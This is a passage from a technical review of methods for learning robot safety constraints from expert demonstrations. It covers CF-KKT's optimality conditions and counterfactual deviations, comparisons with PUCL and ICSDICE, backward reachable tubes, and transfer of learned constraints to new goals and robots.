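A violation rate below 20% doesn't show that the 80% confidence is accurate, because the confidence refers to the constraint, while the violation rate measures how the policy behaves. The return test can also mislead, because a policy may fall short if its training went badly or if no safe policy could reach the target. More demonstrations would solve neither problem. These data sets were also much larger than the 4 to 45 demonstrations that Peng and Billard used.

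### What optimality reveals about the boundary

In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhouyu Zhang, Glen Chou and Chih-Yuan Chiu try to get more information from existing demonstrations. Their method, Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT), learns a local model of the robot's dynamics from safe recordings and uses it to simulate deviations that earn more reward. It also requires the learned constraint to explain why the expert's path was optimal.

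The second part relies on the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which the best solution of a constrained problem normally satisfies. Suppose an arm passes over a cup, its cost is its height $h$, and the hidden rule requires a height of at least 0.2 m. We can write the rule as $c(h) = 0.2 - h \le 0$, so that positive values of $c$ are infeasible. The conditions use a multiplier $\lambda$, which acts as a price on the rule and has nothing to do with the confidence level above. Adding the priced rule to the cost gives the Lagrangian:

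$$L = h + \lambda\,(0.2 - h).$$

At the best height, four conditions hold:

- Stationarity: the slope of $L$ is zero, so $1 - \lambda = 0$.
- Feasibility: $c(h) \le 0$.
- The price isn't negative: $\lambda \ge 0$.
- Complementary slackness: $\lambda\,c(h) = 0$, so the rule has a price only where the solution touches the boundary.

Stationarity gives $\lambda = 1$. Complementary slackness then requires $c(h)=0$, so the best height is 0.2 m. Constraint learning reverses this reasoning. The expert passed at 0.2 m although a lower path would have had a lower cost, so the boundary must be at that height. Where no small change would have lowered the cost, $\lambda$ can be zero and the expert's position gives no information about the boundary.

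For a whole trajectory, the Lagrangian also includes the dynamics $f$, because the robot can't change one state without affecting the next:

$$L = -\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + \sum_t \lambda_t\,c(s_t,a_t) + \sum_t \nu_t^{\top}\bigl(s_{t+1} - f(s_t,a_t)\bigr).$$

CF-KKT trains a network $\hat{c}$ so that each step of the demonstrations, taken separately, comes close to satisfying these conditions. The researchers also tried the full conditions, which link neighboring steps, but the loss became infinite or undefined on two tasks and the return collapsed on the others. An additional term keeps $\hat{c}$ near zero on the expert's states, so the network can't place them all far from the boundary.

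Like the deviations, these conditions require a near-optimal expert. In the disk example, they would place a boundary at the corners of the detour, even though the upper corners are 0.3 m from the disk.

The conditions also depend on the slope of the reward. When the researchers replaced the known reward with a network trained to predict only its values, violations on the half-cheetah rose from 54 to 134 per 1,000 steps. Training the network to match the reward's slope as well reduced them to 51. On an ant robot with a limit on joint speeds, violations rose from 15 to 89 with the first network and fell only to 67 with the second. Matching the slope also requires the true reward function, so it isn't possible when the designer doesn't know the reward.

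### Why a better deviation must be unsafe

The optimality conditions apply only to states the expert visited. Information about other states comes from simulated deviations, made by adding noise to the expert's controls. In the tests, each sampled window had 64 deviations of 24 steps each.

A lemma connects these deviations to the constraint. Let $V^\star(s)$ be the highest return that any safe continuation can earn from state $s$ in the remaining time, or $-\infty$ if no safe continuation exists. For a deviation of $H$ steps that starts from one of the expert's states, define

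$$J = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h\,r(s_h,a_h) + \gamma^H\,V^\star(s_H).$$

If the expert is globally optimal and $J$ is higher for the deviation than for the expert's own controls, then at least one of the deviation's $H$ steps has $c(s_h,a_h) > 0$. As with whole trajectories, if all $H$ steps were safe, following them with the best safe continuation would give a safe trajectory with more reward than the optimal one. Including $V^\star$ prevents the method from selecting deviations that gain reward for 24 steps and lose more afterward.

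In practice, CF-KKT has to estimate both the dynamics and $V^\star$ from safe recordings. The researchers checked the selected deviations against the true constraints of five locomotion tasks. Depending on the task, 92% to 100% of the selected deviations contained at least one infeasible state. This is encouraging, but the researchers don't report the same figure for rejected deviations. The noise added to the controls had a standard deviation of 2, while the controls range only from −1 to 1, so the noise may have caused many violations whether or not the reward improved. In two tasks, practically every selected deviation was infeasible after one step.

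On the half-cheetah, by contrast, none of the selected deviations were infeasible after one step, but 83% were infeasible by the last step, because a robot needs time to reach a forbidden position. On all five tasks, deviations of 24 steps led to fewer violations on average than deviations of 12 or 48 steps.

### What each part contributes

The researchers trained versions of CF-KKT with parts removed and measured the admission rate, the share of transitions (single recorded steps) in a mixed data set that the learned constraint permits. A rate below the true share of feasible transitions suggests that the constraint is too tight, and a rate above it suggests that the constraint is too loose.

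| Task and hidden rule | Truly feasible | Deviations only | Optimality only | Safe demonstrations against deviations | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 77% | 0% | 99% | 2% | 68% |
| Ant, joint-speed limit | 63% | 0% | 89% | 15% | 53% |
| Hopper, foot-angle limit | 45% | 0% | 59% | 9% | 24% |
| Half-cheetah, wall at $x=-3$ | 51% | 0% | 39% | 1% | 36% |
| Walker, speed limit | 26% | 0% | 69% | 4% | 20% |
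| Mean gap from the true share | | 0.526 | 0.232 | 0.463 | 0.123 |

With deviations alone, the constraint rejected every transition on all five tasks. The loss in this version only pushes $\hat{c}$ upward, so a network that forbids everything satisfies it. With the optimality conditions alone, the constraint permitted too much on four of the five tasks, because the training data included no states away from the demonstrations. The full method came closest on average, but it still permitted too little on every task.

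The admission rate doesn't show whether a constraint permits the right transitions. Another version was trained using only the fact that the demonstrations were safe, without deviations or optimality conditions. It admitted between 43% and 48% of transitions on every task, and its mean gap works out to only 0.160. But it distinguished feasible from infeasible transitions little better than chance.

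The researchers therefore also report the AUC, the probability that a random infeasible transition gets a higher value of $\hat{c}$ than a random feasible one. Guessing gives 0.5. The version trained only on safe demonstrations averaged 0.51, the optimality conditions alone 0.564, the full method 0.749 and the deviations alone 0.778. The deviations alone scored highest even though the resulting constraint rejected everything. A higher cutoff would have let it admit many of the safe transitions. The optimality conditions help to set that cutoff, which a user wouldn't know how to choose without knowing the true constraint.

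Leaving the cutoff in the wrong place can make a constraint so tight that the policy becomes ineffective or even unsafe. On the half-cheetah, the constraint that rejected everything led to no violations but a return of −3, compared with 2,338 for the full method. On the ant with limited joint speeds, it led to 163 violations per 1,000 steps, compared with 15 for the full method. This is probably because policy training leaves out every transition the constraint forbids, so the policy had nothing to learn from.

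### What this suggests about the two-step method

The version that contrasts safe demonstrations with deviations is the closest to PU classification. Like PUCL, it learns from states known to be safe and from higher-reward behavior that is probably unsafe somewhere, without using optimality to locate the boundary. This version's constraint was too tight, admitting 1% to 15% of transitions when 26% to 77% were feasible. PUCL's constraints in 3D reaching were also too tight, and the cause may be similar, since neither classifier has direct evidence of how far the forbidden region extends into unvisited space.

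However, the researchers did not test PUCL, which differs from CF-KKT in two important ways. CF-KKT raises the average value along a whole deviation, including its safe steps, while PUCL selects individual states by distance. CF-KKT's deviations also come from large random noise, whereas PUCL's trajectories come from a policy trained to reach the goal.

This version also kept the term that holds $\hat{c}$ near zero on the expert's states. Removing that term raised the admission rates to between 6% and 45%. The hopper's rate of 44.5% was close to the true share of 45.3%, but the half-cheetah's was only 6%. Some of the tightness therefore came from this term, which PUCL, as a PU classifier, does not have. Running PUCL on the same five tasks, with and without the optimality conditions, would show how much of the problem remains.

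### Comparison with an offline method

The main competitor in these tests is ICSDICE, an offline method from 2024, meaning that it runs no new policies while it trains. This avoids new violations, but the method needs existing recordings of a safe expert and of other policies that may have broken the rule. It uses these recordings to construct a distribution of higher-reward behavior, which it then uses to identify unsafe regions.

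On the five locomotion tasks, policies trained with CF-KKT's constraint had 35% to 97% fewer violations than policies trained with ICSDICE's. On the ant with a speed limit, for example, violations fell from 87.5 to 2.8 per 1,000 steps, while the return fell from 1,257 to 1,130. On the other ant task and on the hopper, CF-KKT's policies also had a higher average return. CF-KKT learned its constraint from safe data alone, but the researchers then trained every policy with the mixed recordings. So these results don't show that the whole process, from demonstrations to a finished policy, can work without potentially unsafe data.

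The researchers also compared the methods in four two-dimensional mazes. CF-KKT received about 30,000 safe transitions, and ICSDICE received another 7,000 that might include violations. The unsafe rates in the table come from a planner that used each learned constraint. ICSDICE's IoU of 0.40 in Zigzag is derived from its reported average.

| Maze | IoU, ICSDICE | IoU, CF-KKT | Unsafe rate, ICSDICE | Unsafe rate, CF-KKT | Unsafe rate, true obstacles |
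|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 0.276 | 0.590 | 17.4% | 4.2% | 1.8% |
| Wide | 0.600 | 0.724 | 20.0% | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| Disk | 0.428 | 0.815 | 14.0% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Zigzag | 0.40 | 0.698 | 20.9% | 9.3% | 6.0% |
| Mean | 0.425 | 0.707 | 18.1% | 7.5% | 2.8% |

The IoU scores use the shared cutoff, under which every method forbids 15% of the grid. This fairly compares rankings from methods whose scores have different scales, but it removes the need to choose a cutoff, the step at which the deviations-only version failed. It also limits the possible IoU. For example, if the true obstacle fills 10% of the map, even a perfect ranking scores only 0.67.

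In Wide and Zigzag, the planner reached the goal about equally often with both constraints. Out of 20 starts in Wide, it succeeded from an average of 17.7 with CF-KKT and 18.3 with ICSDICE. In Zigzag, the averages were 18.7 with CF-KKT and 17.3 with ICSDICE. A text version of the results table lists 0.0 of 20 for CF-KKT in the Obstacle maze, although the researchers describe the methods as comparable at reaching the goal.

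That entry is probably a transcription error, perhaps for 20.0. The reward at each step is mostly minus the distance to the goal, so a robot that never arrives should have a very low return. CF-KKT's return in this maze was −55.6. The planner that knew the true obstacles reached the goal from all 20 starts, and its return was slightly worse, at −58.2. IQ-Learn reached the goal from only half the starts, and its return was −89.7.

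## Reusing the constraint for new goals and different robots

The maze experiments in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* also show why a designer might learn a constraint instead of copying the expert. Averaged over the four mazes, IQ-Learn's imitation policy reached the goal from about 9 of 20 starts, while a planner using ICSDICE's constraints reached it from about 18. The planner had an advantage because it used the expert's own controller and didn't have to learn how to reach a goal. But designers often already know how to reach the goal and need the expert only to show what to avoid.

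*Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the related argument that it would be better to learn only the safety part of an expert's behavior, because an imitator needs new expert trajectories for each new task. Kim and colleagues give the example of a kitchen robot, which shouldn't break plates whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table.

### New goals around the same cups

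Peng and Billard tried this with four cups in two layouts. For each layout, they collected demonstrations from a modulated controller and learned the forbidden region with PUCL. They then shifted the starts and goals without retraining, pointed the nominal velocity at the new goal, and let modulation bend it around the learned region. The arm still avoided the cups.

They reported no unsafe rate, IoU or count of goals reached for this test, and did not compare against other methods. The test shows that the transfer can work, but not how often. A learned unsafe region much larger than the true one would also have kept the arm away from the cups, as long as the new goals lay outside it.

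New tasks can expose errors that were harmless before, such as the excess width of the learned region in the disk example. A new route can also cross an obstacle that the original demonstrations could not reveal.

The test changed the goals but not the obstacles, and each layout had its own constraint. A network that receives only the arm's position can't detect that a cup has moved. *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) addresses changing layouts by varying the walls during training. The team then ran a real robot in two obstacle layouts that weren't in the training data. Like the plain classifier, their method treats all of the learner's states as unsafe.

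Modulation itself may also fail with a new goal. Vats, Xia and Figueroa (2026), in *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies*, warn that modulation can trap a robot away from its goal or lead it into an unavoidable collision, depending on the obstacles' shape. They therefore judge a state by the worst safety value along the motion that follows from it, not just by whether the robot is touching an obstacle now.

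### Failure and inevitable failure

The same distinction matters for learned constraints. The failure set $\mathcal{F}$ contains the states in which the robot has already failed, such as a car touching a wall. The backward reachable tube contains every state from which failure is inevitable:

$$\mathrm{BRT}(\mathcal{F}) = \{\, s_0 : \text{no policy can guarantee } s_t \notin \mathcal{F} \text{ for all } t \ge 0 \,\}.$$

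The guarantee has to hold against the worst possible disturbance, such as wind. The tube always includes the failure set.

For a car at distance $x$ from a wall, moving toward it at speed $v$ and braking at $b$, the tube includes every state with

$$x < \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

With $b = 5$ m/s², a car 30 m from the wall can stop in time at 15 m/s, because it needs 22.5 m. At 20 m/s it needs 40 m and will crash, although it hasn't touched anything yet. To distinguish these cases, the constraint needs the car's speed as an input as well as its position.

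In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Mohamad Qadri and colleagues prove that an ideal constraint learner recovers the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which failure is unavoidable. An expert who never fails must have stayed out of the tube, and anyone who stays out of the tube also stays out of the failure set inside it. The best policies are therefore the same whichever set the expert tries to avoid, so demonstrations can't reveal which one it was.

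The proof then considers a single round of learning that starts with no constraint. A classifier separates the policy's states from the expert's, with ideal score

$$\hat{c}(s) = \log \frac{\rho_{\text{policy}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)},$$

where $\rho$ measures how often each one visits the state. High scores mean danger here, unlike those of $\zeta$. If the policy visits every state at least occasionally and the expert visits every state outside the tube, the score is infinite inside the tube and finite everywhere else.

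The result depends mostly on the second condition. The classifier gives an infinite score to every state the expert never visits, and these states form the tube only because the expert has visited every state outside it. In the proof, the expert achieves this coverage because it is rewarded for acting randomly as well as for doing the task. Real demonstrations are far less complete, although demonstrations of many tasks come closer to full coverage.

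The demonstrations may also not include the worst disturbances. An expert who meets only light wind may safely cross a state from which a strong gust would have caused a crash, and the demonstrations would then label part of the worst-case tube as feasible.

### Testing the idea on two cars

Qadri and colleagues tested the result with two simulated cars that had to avoid a circular obstacle of radius 1. Both had a default forward speed of 0.6. The agile car could change this by up to 1.5 up or down and the other by up to 0.7, with the same limits on their turning rates. A disturbance could push either car at up to 0.6 along each axis, or about 0.85 diagonally. The agile car could therefore reverse at 0.9, fast enough to back away from an obstacle ahead despite any push, while the other could reverse at only 0.1.

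Qadri and colleagues collected about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals and applied the multi-task method of Kim and colleagues. The learned regions looked similar to tubes computed separately on a grid of 8 million cells, and the less agile car had the larger tube. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to places the experts rarely visited.

The numerical evidence is less clear. A bar chart gives accuracy, precision, recall and F1 (a combination of the last two), averaged over three runs. According to its caption, the comparison is with the true failure set. If so, the chart doesn't test the claim directly, because that would require a comparison with the tube.

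### What changes with a different robot

A tube depends on how well the robot can stop and turn, so a constraint learned from one robot may not suit another. If the expert's car brakes at 2.5 m/s², the learned constraint forbids traveling at 20 m/s within 80 m of the wall. A car that brakes at 10 m/s² needs only 20 m, so the constraint is much too tight for it.

Qadri and colleagues' assumptions imply that a constraint from a moderately agile robot would not be too tight for a less agile one, although they conclude that it would be. They assume that the less agile robot has the larger tube. Any policy that keeps this robot safe must keep it out of its own tube, and therefore out of the smaller tube inside it, so the inherited constraint rules out nothing that the robot could safely do.

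However, the inherited constraint is safe only if the new robot plans far enough ahead. Suppose a constraint learned from a car that brakes at 5 m/s² forbids driving at 20 m/s within 40 m of a wall. A car that brakes at only 2.5 m/s², and starts braking from 20 m/s at the 40 m mark, hits the wall at about 14 m/s.

Qadri and colleagues suggest recovering the failure set itself by learning a constraint from each of several robots and forbidding only the states that all of these constraints forbid. They haven't tested this, and if one constraint wrongly permits a dangerous state, the combination permits it too. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) give related evidence for learning rewards in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They needed far fewer demonstrations when they chose which dynamics the expert should demonstrate next. In *Understanding Constraint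 Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied when inferred constraints still give near-optimal policies in a new environment, and found a trade-off between simpler learning and wider transfer.

A designer who knows how the expert's controller avoids danger may be able to infer the obstacle directly. *Inverse Safety Filtering* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the action a robot intended with the action its safety filter allowed. The direction of the correction shows which way the obstacle lies, and the filter's known formula gives the distance. For a circular obstacle of known radius, one correction can locate the center. But the learner has to know the intended action, the robot's dynamics and the filter's settings, which is much more than a PU method requires.

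### Does this apply to PU classification?

Part of the result applies to any method, because it concerns what can be learned from demonstrations. The proof that the learner recovers the whole tube does not apply to the PU methods, because it needs a policy that visits every state and they use only higher-reward trajectories. PUCL also leaves most states near the demonstrations out of its infeasible examples. For a fast vehicle, PUCL would probably forbid the parts of the tube that its policy visits and the expert stays well away from.

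The reaching tasks could not have revealed the difference, because the arm sets its velocity directly and can stop at any point. It can therefore avoid a collision from any state outside the obstacle, so the tube and the failure set are the same. This follows from the task definitions; Peng and Billard did not measure it. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* makes the same observation about a simulated point robot that sets its velocity directly.

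A real arm has momentum. If it moves at the task's limit of 0.58 m/s and can slow down at 5 m/s², it travels another 3.4 cm before stopping. This is close to the 3 cm distance threshold in the 3D task, so momentum could matter on hardware.

The half-cheetah also has momentum, and its classifier receives velocities, so the classifier could in principle learn a tube in front of the wall. But Peng and Billard scored the constraint only against the wall, so a correctly learned tube would count as an error. The robots in the 2026 maze tests had momentum too, but the researchers calculated IoU at zero velocity, where a robot outside an obstacle can stay where it is.

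### From constraints to control barrier functions

For some purposes the tube is more useful than the failure set. A control barrier function $B$ is positive inside a safe set and negative outside it, and it limits how quickly a robot may approach the edge. In a simple form, the robot may use a control $u$ only if

$$\dot{B}(s,u) + \alpha B(s) \ge 0,$$

where $\dot{B}$ is the rate at which $B$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. If $B$ is the distance to an obstacle and $\alpha = 1$ per second, a robot 50 cm away may approach at up to 0.5 m/s, and one 10 cm away at up to 0.1 m/s. A safety filter takes the control that the robot would normally use and makes the smallest change that satisfies the condition.

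This works only if the robot can stay in the safe set indefinitely, so states from which failure is inevitable have to count as unsafe. In their October 2025 work, Yuxuan Yang and Hussein Sibai therefore learn a barrier function. They first learn a constraint by contrasting the expert's states with those of a filtered controller, then use it to label new trajectories from a controller that ignores safety. A second network learns the barrier function from these labels and the known dynamics.

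The table gives collision and success rates in percent. ROCBF is the nearest-neighbor baseline, and the last column shows results for a barrier function trained with true safety labels.

| System | ROCBF: collisions / successes | Learned constraint: collisions / successes | True labels: collisions / successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0.0 / 9.8 | 0.0 / 80.6 | 0.0 / 86.2 |
| Inverted pendulum | 5.0 / 95.0 | 0.2 / 99.8 | 0.6 / 99.4 |
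| Car | 69.3 / 6.4 | 1.8 / 97.6 | 0.3 / 99.6 |
| Quadrotor | 75.0 / 0.0 | 17.1 / 77.2 | 1.5 / 98.0 |

The learned labels worked nearly as well as the true ones for the pendulum and the car, but not for the quadrotor. The quadrotor did worse partly because of a shortcut that used a search over a grid of controls instead of the barrier function until the last round. Without the shortcut, its collision rate fell to 9.3% and its success rate rose to 87.6%.

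Yang and Sibai also found that the results depend heavily on the threshold that separates safe from unsafe labels. For the point robot, the learned constraint forbade areas far from the obstacle because the demonstrations were concentrated near it, so a new goal there would be unreachable. The barrier function has no formal guarantee, because a neural network may violate the barrier condition somewhere.

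### Learning from several tasks at once

Demonstrations with different goals can show that such areas are safe. In Kim and colleagues' ant maze, a constraint learned from one task included false walls that blocked more than half of the ten tasks. A single network trained on the demonstrations from all ten recovered roughly the true walls.

Combining ten separately trained classifiers did not work, whether by averaging their outputs or taking the maximum. This is probably because each classifier tends to classify corridors its own expert never used as unsafe. If only two experts used a corridor, as many as eight classifiers may label it unsafe. With pooled data, those two experts' visits count as evidence that the corridor is safe.

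Kim and colleagues also give two conditions for transfer to new rewards. Identifying the constraint exactly requires as many distinct optimal experts as there are state-action pairs, and the constraint must reduce the reward each expert can earn. A grid with 25 cells and four actions would need 100 experts.

The other condition is more realistic. If tasks come at random from a fixed distribution, a constraint learned from enough of them keeps new policies nearly as safe as the expert on average. Halving the allowed error requires about four times as many tasks. The guarantee covers only the average, so a policy can still be unsafe on a rare task.

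PUCL could also use pooled demonstrations by measuring distance to all of them. Its filter would then have to match each trajectory with a demonstration that shares its goal as well as its start. Otherwise the filter would flag a safe trip to a nearby goal as suspicious just because it is shorter than a demonstration to a distant goal.

### When to reuse, refit or collect demonstrations

The table gives practical advice based on these arguments and results.

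| Change | What to do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New goal, with a route through well-demonstrated space | reuse the constraint | the rule and the evidence for it still apply |
| New goal or route in space the experts never visited | collect a demonstration there | the network is only extrapolating |
| The constraint blocks a route that the demonstrations show to be safe | refit with different settings | the data already contain the answer |
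| Someone has moved an obstacle | collect demonstrations in the new layout and refit without the old buffer | old labels may now be wrong |
| Less agile robot | reuse the constraint with a planner that models the new robot | the robot must start braking or turning earlier |
| More agile robot | reuse it if the detours are acceptable, otherwise collect demonstrations from the new robot | the old robot's demonstrations can't show the extra safe states |

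Refitting the constraint to the old demonstrations is unlikely to help with a more agile robot. All the feasible labels come from the old robot, so they provide no direct evidence that the new one can safely drive faster near the wall.

Even when reuse is appropriate, the planned path needs some clearance. In *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (2026), the planner finds a path to the new goal under the learned constraint, then surrounds it with a margin based on the robot model's prediction errors on held-out data. This margin covers errors in the robot model but not in the constraint, so it makes sense to run the new task in simulation and have the expert review the path before the real robot follows it.
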